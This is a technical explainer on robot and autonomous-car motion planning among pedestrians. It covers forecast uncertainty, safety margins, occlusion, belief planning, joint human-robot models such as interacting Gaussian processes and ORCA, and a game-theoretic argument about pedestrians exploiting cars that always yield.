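Raising the limit reduced freezing but increased collisions, although the differences in collisions amount to only two or three runs. The planners also took much less risk than the limit allowed, which Mustafa and colleagues attribute to treating each moment of the plan as independent of the others. Their switching planner runs all three planners at once, estimates the risk of each finished plan, and carries out the least cautious plan whose risk is below 5%. If no plan meets that threshold, the robot brakes. This removed about half of the freezing without adding collisions, but the switching planner collided in 2% of runs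 when pedestrians could also turn diagonally without warning.

Engineers also have to decide what happens when the margins leave no path. If the margins are hard constraints, the search fails and the vehicle usually brakes, whereas soft margins let the software accept a penalty for shrinking them so the vehicle can squeeze through. *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and trajectory optimisation* (2025) compared several kinds of constraint in a narrow corridor. When the forecasts included uncertainty, the planner with hard constraints found no path or collided. In the timed runs with several pedestrians, it took 17.2 seconds and came within 0.42 metres of someone. A chance-constrained planner took 16.4 seconds and came within 0.18 metres. A control barrier function, which limits how quickly the robot may approach a person, cut the time to 6.0 seconds with a closest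 approach of 0.28 metres. The faster planners therefore saved at least some of their time by passing closer to people.

### When the software underestimates the uncertainty

A forecast that understates its uncertainty makes unsafe gaps look safe. Suppose the software in the illustration uses an s of 0.5 metres when the true value is 1.1. At a 1% limit it accepts a gap of 4.9 metres, which leaves a margin of about 1.2 metres on each side. Each person has about a 14% chance of ending up further than that towards the car, and the chance that at least one of the two does is about 27%. The car would drive smoothly into the gap and, if either person did, brake hard or fail to brake in time.

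Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues (2026) measured errors of this kind in *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation*. In their simulation, a wheeled robot passed a cube that moved at about 0.3 metres per second with random changes in acceleration. They compared several ways of setting a safety margin that forecast errors should exceed no more than 5% of the time.

| How the software set the margin | Average margin | Errors that exceeded it |
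|---|---|---|
| Normal distribution fitted to the last 20 errors | 0.18 m | 12.7% |
| Ranking the last 20 errors | 0.21 m | 10.0% |
| Fixed in advance from 50 other runs | 0.21 m | 5.4% |
| Markov's inequality applied to the last 20 errors | 0.53 m | 1.0% |

Assuming a bell curve understated the risk by a factor of two and a half. Markov's inequality holds for any distribution and gives a margin of √(mean squared error / ε), where ε is the accepted probability of an error at least as large as the margin. At ε = 5%, the margin is about 4.5 times the typical error, which made it three times as wide as the bell curve's. In 300 pairs of runs, adding this margin cut the share of runs with physical contact from 10.0% to 1.3% and lengthened the runs by only 0.68 seconds on average. The delay was small because the robot had only one obstacle to avoid and room to go around it. In a crowd, the same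 margin would add more than a metre to every gap.

Calibration, which matches a forecast's predicted uncertainty to its actual errors, also seems to help most in denser crowds. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) tested a planner in a Y-shaped corridor with 3 to 12 pedestrians. Removing the calibration step consistently lowered the planner's success rate when there were more pedestrians.

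Standard accuracy scores don't always show how a forecast will affect driving, because a planner responds to the forecast's spread as well as its centre. In *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction*, Aslam, Derajic and colleagues (2025) ran a learned forecasting model on a physical robot. The model cut forecast errors by up to 76% in sparse settings compared with a constant-velocity model, but its forecasts were also broader and more cautious, and its accuracy scores did not match how well the robot drove.

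### Margins from past forecast errors

Conformal prediction sets margins from measured forecast errors, without assuming the errors follow a bell curve or any other particular distribution. In the simplest version, engineers collect a large set of errors and choose the margin that would have covered, say, 95% of them. The margin will cover 95% of future errors only if they resemble the collected ones. People hurrying for a train, for example, may behave quite differently from the people in the collected data.

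Adaptive versions therefore change the margin during the journey. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) adjust it after each forecast error. If the target is for 5% of errors to exceed the margin, each error larger than the margin widens it by 0.95 of a step, and each smaller error narrows it by 0.05 of a step. Each widening offsets 19 narrowings, so the margin settles where about one error in 20 exceeds it. Several copies of the rule run at once with different step sizes, and the software favours those that have recently worked best.

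A run of misses can widen an adaptive margin until the robot has nowhere to go. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot crossing a 10-metre square with 4 to 12 people in it, or only 0.04 to 0.12 people per square metre. One of the planners tested was a receding-horizon planner with adaptive conformal margins as constraints. With eight people walking towards the robot, this planner took 102 seconds on average and never reached the goal within the time limit. The paper's own planner averaged 39 seconds and succeeded in 90% of runs in the same scene, while a planner that reacted only to people's current positions collided in every run. Each figure comes from just 10 runs, but the differences are large.

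The software was so cautious that in one run through a crowd moving in all directions, the robot drove in a large loop and kept changing speed. When the crowd's behaviour differed from what the forecasting model had learned, the adaptive margin repeatedly became infinite. Methods that kept the margin finite raised the success rate in the mixed crowd from 20% to 100%. The share of runs with a collision also rose from 10% to 20%, a difference of one run.

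Averages over a whole journey can also hide failures at the worst moments. In Febbraro and colleagues' simulation, the cube moved steadily and then began to change speed at random. Forecasts made just as the change began, for 1.4 to 1.6 seconds ahead, were wrong by more than the margin in over 99% of runs, even with the wide Markov margin. The software had estimated its errors from the steady period, when they were tiny. The same problem arises when a pedestrian walks steadily along the kerb and then turns into the road, because a margin based on her past movement widens only after she has turned.

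Yao and colleagues gave the margins to a learned planner and penalised it in training for entering them, rather than using hard constraints. The planner reached the goal in 96.9% of simulated runs, compared with 92.7% for a similar learned planner without the margins or the penalty, but it was slower, averaging 17.5 seconds instead of 12.9. A receding-horizon planner in the same simulation succeeded in 73.8% of runs and collided in 25.5%.

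### Planning for the worst case

Some planners compute a reachable set for each person instead of using probabilities. The set contains every position the person could get to in a given time at an assumed top speed. If the car's path avoids all the reachable sets, nobody who keeps to that speed can cause a collision. The sets represent uncertainty about where people will go, and they grow with the assumed speed and the time the planner looks ahead. Mustafa and colleagues note that planners that allow for every possible movement are often too conservative and may find no path in a crowd.

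A milder rule requires only that the car be able to stop before anyone could reach it. As before, the car in the illustration brakes at 5 metres per second squared after a half-second delay. If people walk at up to 1.3 metres per second, it needs a gap of 8.2 metres at 30 km/h, 5.3 metres at 10 km/h and 4.6 metres at 5 km/h. However slowly it drives, it needs more than 3.9 metres, because people can move during the half-second delay. If the rule must also cover joggers at 3 metres per second, the gap needed at 10 km/h grows to 8.9 metres.

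Formal safety rules shrink these sets by assuming that other road users behave within reasonable limits. The best known are those of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which researchers at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed in 2017. They define a minimum safe distance based on the car's response time and on limits on how hard each road user will accelerate or brake. When the distance becomes too short, the car has to respond, normally by braking. Engineers can prove that a car following the rules will not cause a collision, but the proof holds only if other road users stay within the assumed limits. Setting the limits for pedestrians wide enough to include a child who suddenly runs makes the car freeze again.

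A car that plans for the worst case waits until almost everyone has left the crossing. It may even wait for people who are clearly walking away, because they could turn round.

### People hidden from view

An autonomous car can't forecast the path of a person hidden behind a parked van because it has no record of their movement, so its planner has to assume that someone may emerge. A common method places an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of the hidden area and plans as if that person were about to step out.

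If the van is parked a metre from the car's path and somebody walks out from behind it, the 0.8 seconds of warning are enough for the car to stop only if it is travelling at less than 5 km/h. A child running at 3 metres per second reaches the path in a third of a second, which is less than the car's half-second delay, so the car cannot stop in time at any speed. More generally, a rule that allows no risk may keep the car from moving until it has seen the whole hidden area (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2025, *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*).

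Wang and colleagues therefore allow a small risk. They first simulated many approaches to a junction where pedestrians walk out from behind a parked truck, and recorded how often each combination of position and speed led to a collision. Their controller adjusts the car's acceleration to keep the estimated risk below a limit. The car slows down well before the truck and speeds up once it passes a critical point. The table gives average times and the share of 50 runs without a collision. The risk limit was 10% for the slow start and 5% for the fast one.

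| Controller | Start 180 m away at 2 m/s | Start 120 m away at 6 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-limited | 26.9 s, 98% | 23.5 s, 98% |
| Brakes whenever there is any risk | 55.5 s, 100% | 31.4 s, 98% |
| Reachable sets for imaginary pedestrians | 38.3 s, 94% | 29.2 s, 90% |
| Always stops at the junction | 34.6 s, 96% | 28.8 s, 96% |
| Holds a steady speed | 32.7 s, 100% | 9.3 s, 74% |

The reachable-set planner had some collisions despite planning for the worst case, because its model of the car was slightly inaccurate. The slow start was a poor test of safety, since even a car that ignored hidden people had no collisions there. From the faster start, the risk-limited controller was quicker than the other cautious ones and at least as safe. But Wang and colleagues knew where the pedestrians would emerge, how often and at what speed. On a real street, engineers would have to estimate all three,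 and if an estimate was too low, the car would have the same problem as one with overconfident forecasts.

People in a crowd hide one another. A planner that assumes somebody could step out from behind every adult has very little free space left, but without that assumption it may fail to account for a hidden child.

### Planning over beliefs about intentions

The methods described so far mostly look for one path that is safe whatever people do. A driver often slows down instead, watches for another second, and then decides. Engineers can represent this as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, which is a model for making decisions when part of the situation is hidden. For a car, the hidden part is what each pedestrian intends to do. The software keeps a probability for each possible intention and updates these probabilities, together called a belief, with every observation.

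Suppose the software estimates a 50% chance that a man at the kerb will cross, and he takes a step forward. If 80% of people who are about to cross take such a step, and 20% of people who are about to wait do, the probability that he will cross rises to 80%. A second step raises it to 94%. A POMDP planner takes such future observations into account when choosing what to do now. It can therefore pick a plan such as "slow to 10 km/h, then continue if he stays put and stop if he steps out". A planner that needs a single safe path might have to stop at once.

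Planning under uncertainty takes a lot of computation. The combinations of possible movements multiply with every extra person, and the software also has to account for what the car might observe and how it could respond. Practical planners therefore examine only a sample of these futures. In 2015, Bai, Cai and colleagues used a POMDP planner to drive a robotic golf cart among pedestrians and updated its plan about three times a second. A person walks about 0.4 metres between updates, which is acceptable for a slow cart but less so for a car at 30 km/h. Wang and colleagues say that POMDP planners for hidden pedestrians often need powerful onboard computers.

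*DriveMind* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a vision-language model, a neural network that processes images and text. The system keeps several weighted written explanations of the scene. About twice a second, it updates the explanations, scores them against new camera images and adjusts their weights. A faster controller steers the car using all of them in proportion to their weights. In one example, the car had to turn left near a cyclist at a crosswalk. Four explanations began with equal weights, but as the cyclist started to cross, the balance shifted until 78% of the weight was on slowing down and 22% was on stopping.

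On 220 short simulated routes, the system's driving score was 81.4 when it kept several explanations and 68.5 when it used one at a time. Its success rate in situations where the car had to give way rose from 30% to 70%. Its efficiency score fell from 135 to 115, so some of the improvement came from driving more slowly. The car still completed only 54% of routes successfully. The weights measure only how strongly the system favours each explanation, not how likely it is to be true, so engineers could not use them to enforce a 1% risk limit.

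When a belief planner fails, the car tends to hesitate rather than freeze. It slows early, rolls forward, and slows again when someone shifts their weight. If the observations never resolve the uncertainty, the car keeps waiting for more evidence. In one of DriveMind's night-time scenes, the weight of the leading explanation never rose much above 0.6.

### Ways to keep the car moving, and their costs

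*Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) uses the term "uncertainty explosion" for the point at which the combined forecasts block every movement. A simple fix is to limit how far the forecasts can spread. If the software caps s at 0.5 metres, the car in the illustration never needs more than 4.9 metres of space at 1% risk per person. But if the true value of s is 1.1 metres, the cap brings back the 14% risk. A cap makes sense only if the car will get better information before it has to commit.

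Frequent replanning gives the car that information. With the random walking in Mustafa and colleagues' simulations, s is about 0.45 metres for a forecast four seconds ahead but only 0.22 metres for one second ahead. The shorter forecast shrinks the gap in the illustration from 4.7 metres to 3.6. The car cannot get the full reduction, because it takes 2.7 seconds to clear the crossing at 10 km/h and needs forecasts for that whole time. This puts the gap at about 4.3 metres.

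Planning also takes longer when there are more obstacles. With 16 stationary obstacles, the slowest 1% of Febbraro and colleagues' planning cycles took at least 0.36 seconds, although the planner in their main tests needed a new command every 0.2 seconds. They cut this to 0.26 seconds by treating nearby obstacles as one group, but the robot can then no longer pass between members of a group.

Creeping forward lets a car use smaller gaps and gives its sensors a better view past a parked van. In the worst case, the required gap falls from 8.2 metres at 30 km/h to 4.6 metres at 5 km/h, but hardly shrinks any further below that speed. The car also spends longer on the crossing, where it may get stuck if the gap closes.

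Guo and colleagues give their planner fallback options. It first computes a path using soft margins, then checks that path against the full ones. If the path fails, the software checks a short list of alternatives, such as holding position, slowing down or braking while turning. If those fail too, the robot brakes and the software records that it could not certify any option as safe. With eight people in the square, the robot took 28.8 seconds on average, compared with 46.8 for a planner that enforced the margins almost rigidly. Its closest approach averaged 0.56 metres instead of 0.65. Leaving out the check saved another two seconds but reduced the distance to 0.52 metres. For a car, the hard part is finding a safe fallback, since stopping halfway across a cycle lane may not be safe.

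Sathyamoorthy and colleagues developed Frozone to keep a robot out of areas where it is likely to get stuck. The software identifies pedestrians who are moving closer to the robot and predicts where they will be a short time later. It then draws the smallest convex shape that encloses those positions. If the robot is heading into this zone, it either turns by the smallest angle that avoids the zone or aims for the nearest pedestrian's current position so that it passes behind them.

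In the trials where one pedestrian walked up to the robot and stopped, Frozone never froze. Its advantage was smaller among several people. In a corridor with 15 pedestrians, it reached the goal in 60% of runs, against 40% for the dynamic window approach, but the two methods succeeded equally often in both tests with people walking in random directions. The robot also does not use gaps inside the zone, even wide ones, and it needs room to turn away early, which a car in a traffic lane often lacks. Above 1 person per square metre, the system switches Frozone off and relies on a learned planner. Sathyamoorthy and colleagues designed the method without assuming that people would move aside for the robot, but they concede that it cannot eliminate freezing unless people do.

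## The case that planners wrongly treat people as ignoring the car

Most of the planners described so far use a predict-then-plan design, in which they forecast people's movements as if the car were absent, then look for a path around the forecasts. Such a planner may reject a gap that people would have widened for the car, so the car freezes. Researchers who object to this design want to replace the separate forecast with a joint model, which forecasts how the people and the car will move in response to each other.

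### Why a perfect forecast may not be enough

Trautman and Krause made the case in 2010 by considering a planner that knows the future. Every planner tries to keep some cost low, such as the length of the path plus a heavy penalty for coming too close to anyone. A real planner has to commit to a path before it is clear what people will do. A planner with a perfect forecast can choose the best path for whatever they are going to do, so its average cost cannot be higher:

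average of (lowest cost in each future) ≤ lowest (average cost over all futures)

Suppose there are two gaps ahead of the car and one is about to close, with each equally likely to be the one that does. A planner that has to commit now picks the wrong gap half the time, while one with a perfect forecast always picks the gap that stays open. A real planner can improve on its first guess by watching and replanning, but it cannot do better than the planner with a perfect forecast.

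However, the robot can get stuck even with a perfect forecast, a case Trautman works through in his thesis. Once the planner knows where everyone will walk, their paths are fixed, and the robot has to fit into the space that remains. That space shrinks as more people enter the same area, so even the best available path gets worse. Uncertainty about the paths shrinks it further. Better forecasts alone therefore cannot prevent the robot from freezing in a dense enough crowd.

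People do get through such crowds because, according to Trautman, they make room for one another. A camera above the door of a university building in Zurich recorded several people walking side by side, with no usable gap between them, as another person came the other way. Once they noticed that person, they all changed course slightly and a gap opened. A planner given the exact paths the group would have taken without that person there would have found the way blocked. The same thing can happen with very few people, for instance when three friends walk abreast along a narrow path.

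### How much room people would have to make

With a perfect forecast, a vehicle would need no extra space for uncertainty. The car in the earlier illustration would then need 2.6 metres between the centres of two people, and a robot half a metre wide would need 1.1 metres. If people stand on an even grid, the gaps are too small for the car above about 0.15 people per square metre, and for the robot above about 0.83. The table shows how far each of two neighbours would have to move sideways to let the vehicle through.

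| People per m² | Even spacing | Each moves, for the car | Each moves, for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.2 m | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.8 m | 0.39 m | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 m | 0.59 m | 0 |
| 1 | 1.0 m | 0.80 m | 0.05 m |

At 0.3 people per square metre, two people could each move less than a normal step and open a gap that no forecast would have shown. At 1 person per square metre, moving 0.8 metres would take them into their neighbours' space, so the neighbours would have to move too.

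The same arithmetic shows that forecasts matter more for cars than Trautman suggests when he writes that individual prediction has "little to do with" freezing. With a realistic forecast and a 1% risk per person, the car could fit between people only below about 0.04 people per square metre. Perfect forecasts would raise that limit nearly fourfold, to 0.15. The car would need people to cooperate only above that density, and only if no wider gap opened by chance.

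### When waiting is enough

People in real crowds are unevenly spaced, so a car with a perfect forecast could wait for a wide gap. Suppose people walk one way over a crossing 3 metres deep, at random intervals and at 1.3 metres per second. A car driving at 10 km/h takes 2.7 seconds to clear the crossing, and each person takes 2 seconds to clear the strip the car needs. The car therefore needs a gap of 4.7 seconds in the stream of people. If q people pass per second and the car needs a gap of g seconds, the average wait is

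wait = (e^(qg) − 1) / q − g

This comes to about 3 seconds at 0.05 people per square metre, 20 seconds at 0.15, more than three minutes at 0.3, and over an hour at 0.5.

Waits on a real street would often be shorter, because people who walk in groups leave longer gaps between groups. At signalled crossings, the stream of people also stops when the walk signal ends. Waiting is therefore a reasonable answer to the argument at many signalled crossings, but a much weaker one at crossings without signals, on streets that cars and pedestrians share, or outside a stadium after a match.

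### A forecast for each thing the car might do

Trautman's proof assumes that people will follow the same paths whatever the robot does. If people react, there is no single future to forecast. A woman on the crossing may keep walking if the car waits but pause if it creeps forward. A complete forecast would include a separate future for each plan the car might choose, and a planner with that forecast could find the gap that opens when the car creeps forward. The argument therefore counts only against forecasts that leave out the car. Joint planning needs a harder kind of forecast, because the software has to estimate how strangers will respond to a movement the car has not made yet.

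Forecasts that ignore the car's effect on people can also appear accurate when they are misleading. If the car stops because its software expects people to keep walking, they probably will, because the car has stopped. The forecast is then scored as correct, but the recording doesn't show what people would have done if the car had moved.

### Interacting Gaussian processes

Trautman and Krause's solution, interacting Gaussian processes, treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicts everyone's movements together.

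The software starts with a separate forecast for each person and for the robot. Each forecast is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over whole paths, defined by an average path and a function that describes how far and how smoothly the real path may stray from it. Trautman fitted this function to recorded tracks so that it allowed for straight walking, gentle curves and sensor noise. The software treats a person's destination as a measurement of where the path ends, which makes the rest of the path more certain.

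The software then multiplies the separate forecasts together, along with a factor that makes near-collisions improbable. For each pair of agents at each future moment, the factor is

1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets the strength of the effect. With α at 0.99, the factor is 0.01 if the two would be in the same place, 0.40 if they would be h apart, and 0.87 at twice that distance. Combinations of paths in which two agents nearly collide therefore become very unlikely, while those in which everyone keeps well apart hardly change.

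The software plans by looking for the most probable combination of paths. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, and then the software replans.

In a simplified example, a robot and a pedestrian are walking straight at each other. Each can continue straight or step aside by a distance h, and they step to opposite sides. Before the software accounts for the other agent, it gives the robot a 40% chance of stepping aside. The last two columns compare a flexible pedestrian, who also has a 40% chance, with a determined one, who has a 5% chance.

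| Who steps aside | Factor | Flexible pedestrian | Determined pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.01 | 1% | 3% |
| Robot only | 0.40 | 29% | 81% |
| Pedestrian only | 0.40 | 29% | 6% |
| Both | 0.87 | 41% | 9% |

The most probable outcome with the flexible pedestrian is that both step aside, so the robot moves only part of the way and leaves the rest to the pedestrian. It steps aside alone for the determined pedestrian. Trautman likewise argues that if somebody in a real encounter keeps coming without making room, the evidence of their movement eventually outweighs the expectation that they will cooperate, and the robot goes around them.

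A planner that chooses the most probable outcome ignores how bad the other outcomes would be. A 1% chance that neither side gives way may be acceptable for a slow, 20-kilogram robot but not for a car, so a car would still need a separate limit on collision risk. That limit could make the car freeze again.

The model of people is also crude. Vemula, Muelling and Oh (2017), in *Modeling Cooperative Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, object that the original method assumes everyone's destination is known and uses a hand-written factor for how people interact. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, dealt with part of this by allowing several possible destinations. They took these from the places where people lingered in a cafeteria, and gave more weight to those that best fitted a person's movement so far.

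Vemula and colleagues instead learned the interactions from recordings of pedestrians. Their software counts the neighbours in each cell of a grid around a person, then predicts the person's velocity from those counts and a likely destination. It forecast longer paths better than an established method, but it needs a list of possible destinations in advance. These are the food counters and tills in a cafeteria, but they could be almost anywhere on a street.

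Trautman first tested interacting Gaussian processes on the Zurich recording. In each of ten runs, the planner had the same start and destination as a real pedestrian, while everyone else moved as they had in the recording. The joint planner's paths averaged 370 pixels, compared with 378 for the real pedestrians. A planner that used the same kind of forecasts but didn't model cooperation averaged 403 pixels, because it tended to go around the crowd.

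The people in the recording had already made room for the pedestrian whom the planner replaced, and they could not react to the planner itself. The test therefore showed that the joint planner predicted the gap would open, but not whether people would open one for a robot. To find out, Trautman then ran the robot among real people in the cafeteria.

### Sharing the work of avoiding a collision

One simpler way to include people's reactions is to assume that everyone will give way. Trautman and Krause reject this because it treats the crowd as something the robot can control, which could make the robot aggressive and dangerous. Their objection applies much less to forecasts that take the car's plan into account without assuming that people always yield. Such a forecast might, for example, give a pedestrian a 70% chance of stopping if the car moves forward.

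Another approach has the robot and the person share equally in avoiding a collision. It builds on the velocity obstacle, which Fiorini and Shiller define in *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments using Velocity Obstacles* as the set of robot velocities that would lead to a collision with an obstacle moving at a given velocity. The robot avoids a collision by choosing a velocity outside this set.

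If two robots both use this rule, each may swerve far enough to avoid the collision by itself. On the next step, both detect that their original courses are free and turn back, so they can keep swerving in and out. People sometimes do something similar in a corridor, when both step to the same side and then back. Researchers call this a reciprocal dance. *The Colliding Reciprocal Dance Problem* points out that a vehicle's inertia makes such a dance more likely to end in a collision, since a heavy vehicle cannot quickly undo a movement.

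Reciprocal velocity obstacles, which van den Berg, Lin and Manocha introduced in 2008, avoid the oscillation by having each agent make half of the correction. Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance, or ORCA, turns this into a precise rule. Let u be the smallest change in the two agents' relative velocity that would prevent a collision within a set time, and let n be the direction of that change. An agent now moving at velocity v₀ has to choose a new velocity v that satisfies

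(v − v₀ − u/2) · n ≥ 0

The agent therefore makes at least half of the needed change. Each neighbour adds one such constraint, and the agent chooses the allowed velocity closest to the one it prefers. A computer can solve this small problem very quickly, even for large simulated crowds.

For example, if a robot and a pedestrian are 4 metres apart and each is moving toward the other at 1 metre per second, they will meet in two seconds. To pass with 0.55 metres between their centres, they need a combined sideways speed of about 0.28 metres per second, and ORCA assigns 0.14 to each. If the pedestrian is looking at a phone and doesn't move aside, the robot makes only half the necessary correction. It can correct again at the next step, but with less time and room.

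*Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, by Trautman and Patel, describes tests in which a robot using reciprocal velocity obstacles behaved erratically when its tracking was noisy. It sometimes failed to respond to a single person walking straight towards it. People also do not follow a fixed rule for how much each should do to avoid a collision.

That assumption causes trouble in simulations as well. Many researchers test their planners on simulated people controlled by ORCA. Trautman and Patel found that the best strategy in such a crowd was to drive blindly in a straight line, because the simulated people always got out of the way. Trautman and Patel also tested a learned planner that had no collisions in its developers' simulations. On recordings of real pedestrians, it came dangerously close to someone in 17% of runs. A joint planner may therefore succeed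 among simulated people only because it has learned that they will move.

### Planning for the effect on people

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues developed planners that choose a car's movement partly for the effect it will have on other people. The software models a human driver as someone pursuing goals of their own, such as making progress without a collision. For each plan the car could follow, it works out the driver's best response:

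driver's response = the action that is best for the driver, given the car's plan

car's plan = the plan that is best for the car, given that response

A car changing lanes might therefore edge towards the next lane because its model predicts that the driver behind will slow down. Trautman (2017), in *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes*, notes that such models produced efficient behaviour that people could understand, but with only one person and one robot. It was unclear whether the method would work with many people.

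How assertive the car is depends largely on how its software models pedestrians' goals. If the software assumes that pedestrians will do almost anything to avoid a collision, it is again assuming that everyone gives way, and the car's best plan is to keep driving. Real pedestrians also cannot see the car's plan and have to infer it from how the car moves.

In *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation*, Sun, Baldini and colleagues (2024) object that many joint planners take cooperation for granted by assuming that people and robots share an objective. They model the encounter as a game in which each agent weighs its own collision risk against leaving its preferred path. Their planner looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own.

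When two people meet in a corridor, both keeping to their right is one equilibrium, and both keeping to their left is another. A planner that picked one equilibrium would predict that the other person will follow it exactly. Sun and colleagues instead use a mixed strategy, which gives a probability to each possible path, so the robot can allow for both sides until the other person's choice becomes clear. Unlike Sadigh and colleagues' formulation above, their game has no agent that chooses first and leaves the others to respond.

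These models can help only if people are able and willing to move. *Target Reaching Behaviour for Unfreezing the Robot* (2020) points out that interacting Gaussian processes suit people who are already walking. A robot may have to ask a standing group to let it pass, and *L2B* (2020) includes such requests among the robot's possible actions. A car can use its horn or lights to ask, but few pedestrians would consider the horn polite.

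The law also limits how much a car should rely on pedestrians to cooperate. Pedestrians with a walk signal have priority at a crossing, so a car that relies on them to step aside would be driving badly even if they did. Joint planning is easier to justify where pedestrians and drivers normally negotiate for space, such as in a car park or on a shared street.

### The cost of planning for everyone together

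Joint planning takes far more computation than planning for the car alone. Trautman and Patel illustrate this with agents that can each move in eight directions at every time step. With n agents and T steps, there are 8^(nT) possible sequences of movements. For five agents and five steps, that is 8²⁵, or about 4 × 10²². A computer checking a billion sequences per second would need more than a million years. If the planner treated the other agents' paths as fixed, it would have only 8⁵, or 32,768, sequences to check for its own vehicle.

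Practical planners don't check every sequence. Trautman's original method draws a random path for each agent from that agent's separate forecast, combines the paths, and weights each combination by the factor for near-collisions. The calculation can run in parallel and becomes as accurate as required with enough samples. In a dense crowd, however, most random combinations contain at least one near-collision, so few samples are useful.

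The planner can also consider fewer people. In the cafeteria, Trautman and colleagues gave it only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. This makes the calculation manageable, but the planner cannot predict when somebody outside the five will block one of them from stepping aside.

Trautman's 2017 paper reduces the number of choices by planning over whole paths. A planner that samples movements step by step needs on the order of 2^(2nT) samples for n agents and T steps, or about 10¹⁵ when both are five. If it only has to decide whether to pass each agent on the left or the right, and a Gaussian process fills in the smooth paths, the number falls to about 2ⁿ, or 32 for five agents. With 20 agents, there would still be about a million combinations.

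Trautman and Patel's later planner starts from a few likely sets of paths and improves each one step by step. It includes only the people who significantly affect the robot's path and ignores how those people react to one another. The planner can end up with a good combination of paths that isn't the best one, because passing on the left and passing on the right can each be better than any slightly different path. The table compares the planner with random sampling and the dynamic window approach in 181 replays of part of the Zurich recording. The closest any two real people came to each other was 0.21 metres.

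| Planner | Came closer than 0.21 m | Path over 25% longer than the pedestrian's | Average replanning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint planner, improved step by step | 5% | 1% | 0.2 s |
| Joint planner, 100,000 random samples | 17% | 62% | 2.3 s |
| Dynamic window approach | 24% | 48% | 0.1 s |

Much of the difference between the two joint planners came from how well they searched, since their models were similar. A joint model helps little if the software cannot find a good plan in time. The tests were replays in which people could not react to the car, so the figures for close approaches may be too high for a planner that relies on people's cooperation.

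The amount of computation joint models require may help explain why the industry was slow to adopt them. Trautman and Patel gathered from conversations with engineers that self-driving companies were reluctant to discuss joint models between about 2010 and 2017. The companies were concentrating on situations that seemed not to need such models, and became more interested when they turned to merging and junctions.

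### Joint planners since 2024

Newer software can solve small versions of the problem in real time. Sun and colleagues designed their game for moving through crowds, which made its equilibrium much easier to compute than a general game's. Their planner runs on a low-power computer aboard a four-legged robot. It matched human performance on a benchmark of recorded pedestrians, and they also demonstrated it among real people.

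*Deploying SICNav in the Field* (Samavi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2025) combined receding-horizon planning with ORCA. While searching for the robot's path, the planner calculates how each modelled person would respond to that path under ORCA. It can therefore choose a route that requires somebody to move slightly, if it predicts that they will. The planner looks two seconds ahead and models the responses of only the two people whom the robot would otherwise hit soonest. It treats everyone else as stationary. Each calculation took about 0.1 seconds on a powerful laptop.

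The robot drove 6.73 kilometres around a university campus in Munich in just under two hours. Its operators took control 49 times, about once every 137 metres. More than half of the takeovers happened on or near pavements beside roads, which Samavi and colleagues attribute to the robot's inability to detect downward steps. The robot detected only about three people at a time on average, and the trial included no predict-then-plan system for comparison. The trial showed that a joint planner can run on a real robot in light pedestrian traffic, but not whether the robot froze less often as a result.

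*NavThinker* (2026) notes that methods combining prediction and planning in one optimisation often need heavy computation. It instead uses a world model, a neural network that predicts how the scene will change after each action the robot might take. *TRACER* (2026) applies joint prediction of people's responses to several robots at once. Such learned models can avoid hand-written rules like ORCA's equal split, but they need examples of people reacting to robots. If those examples come from simulated crowds that always move aside, the network will learn to predict that real people will too.

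## The case that people take advantage of a car that always yields

How people respond to a car depends partly on what they have learned to expect from it. Someone who steps in front of a human driver takes a small chance that the driver is looking at a phone. If they are sure a driverless car will brake, they have little reason to wait for it. The car could then freeze even with a good joint model, because the model would correctly predict that people will keep walking in front of it.

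*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) makes this argument using the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. On most streets, pedestrians give way to cars even where they have priority, because they have more to lose in a collision and cannot be sure that the driver is sober and paying attention. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), a summary for planners, predicts that people will cross "with impunity" in front of driverless cars that have enough room to stop. Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane for the same reason.

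### The yielding game

Suppose a pedestrian loses 1 by waiting, nothing by crossing first, and C in a collision.

| Pedestrian's loss | Car gives way | Car proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian waits | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian crosses | 0 | C |

If the car proceeds with probability p, a pedestrian who crosses has an expected loss of pC, while one who waits always loses 1. Waiting is better only if p is above 1/C. If C is 1,000, any chance above 0.1% that the car will proceed makes waiting the better choice. If the car always yields, p is 0 and crossing is always better.

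The car also loses time by waiting, so the game has two stable outcomes. Either the pedestrian goes first and the car waits, or the reverse. By custom the car often goes first, but if its software always yields, the pedestrian goes first everywhere. Human drivers also vary, so a pedestrian who gets away with stepping in front of one learns little about the next. Cars running the same software behave alike, so a few successful tests may be enough to show a pedestrian that the others will stop too.

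The same arithmetic gives people a reason to be careful. If waiting takes ten seconds, a C of 1,000 means that a collision is only as bad as losing less than three hours, which is far too low for a serious injury. If C is a million, a one-in-a-million chance that the car's sensors or brakes will fail is enough to justify waiting. Nobody can judge such small probabilities at the kerb, so people probably rely on habit and on what they have seen others get away with.

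Even a car that always yields somewhat deters people from stepping out when it is moving fast, because it cannot stop instantly. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 11 metres to stop, so stepping out 8 metres ahead of it is dangerous. Once the car has slowed to 10 km/h, the next person can safely step out much closer to it. In a crowd, the first person to cross therefore makes it easier for everyone else to follow.

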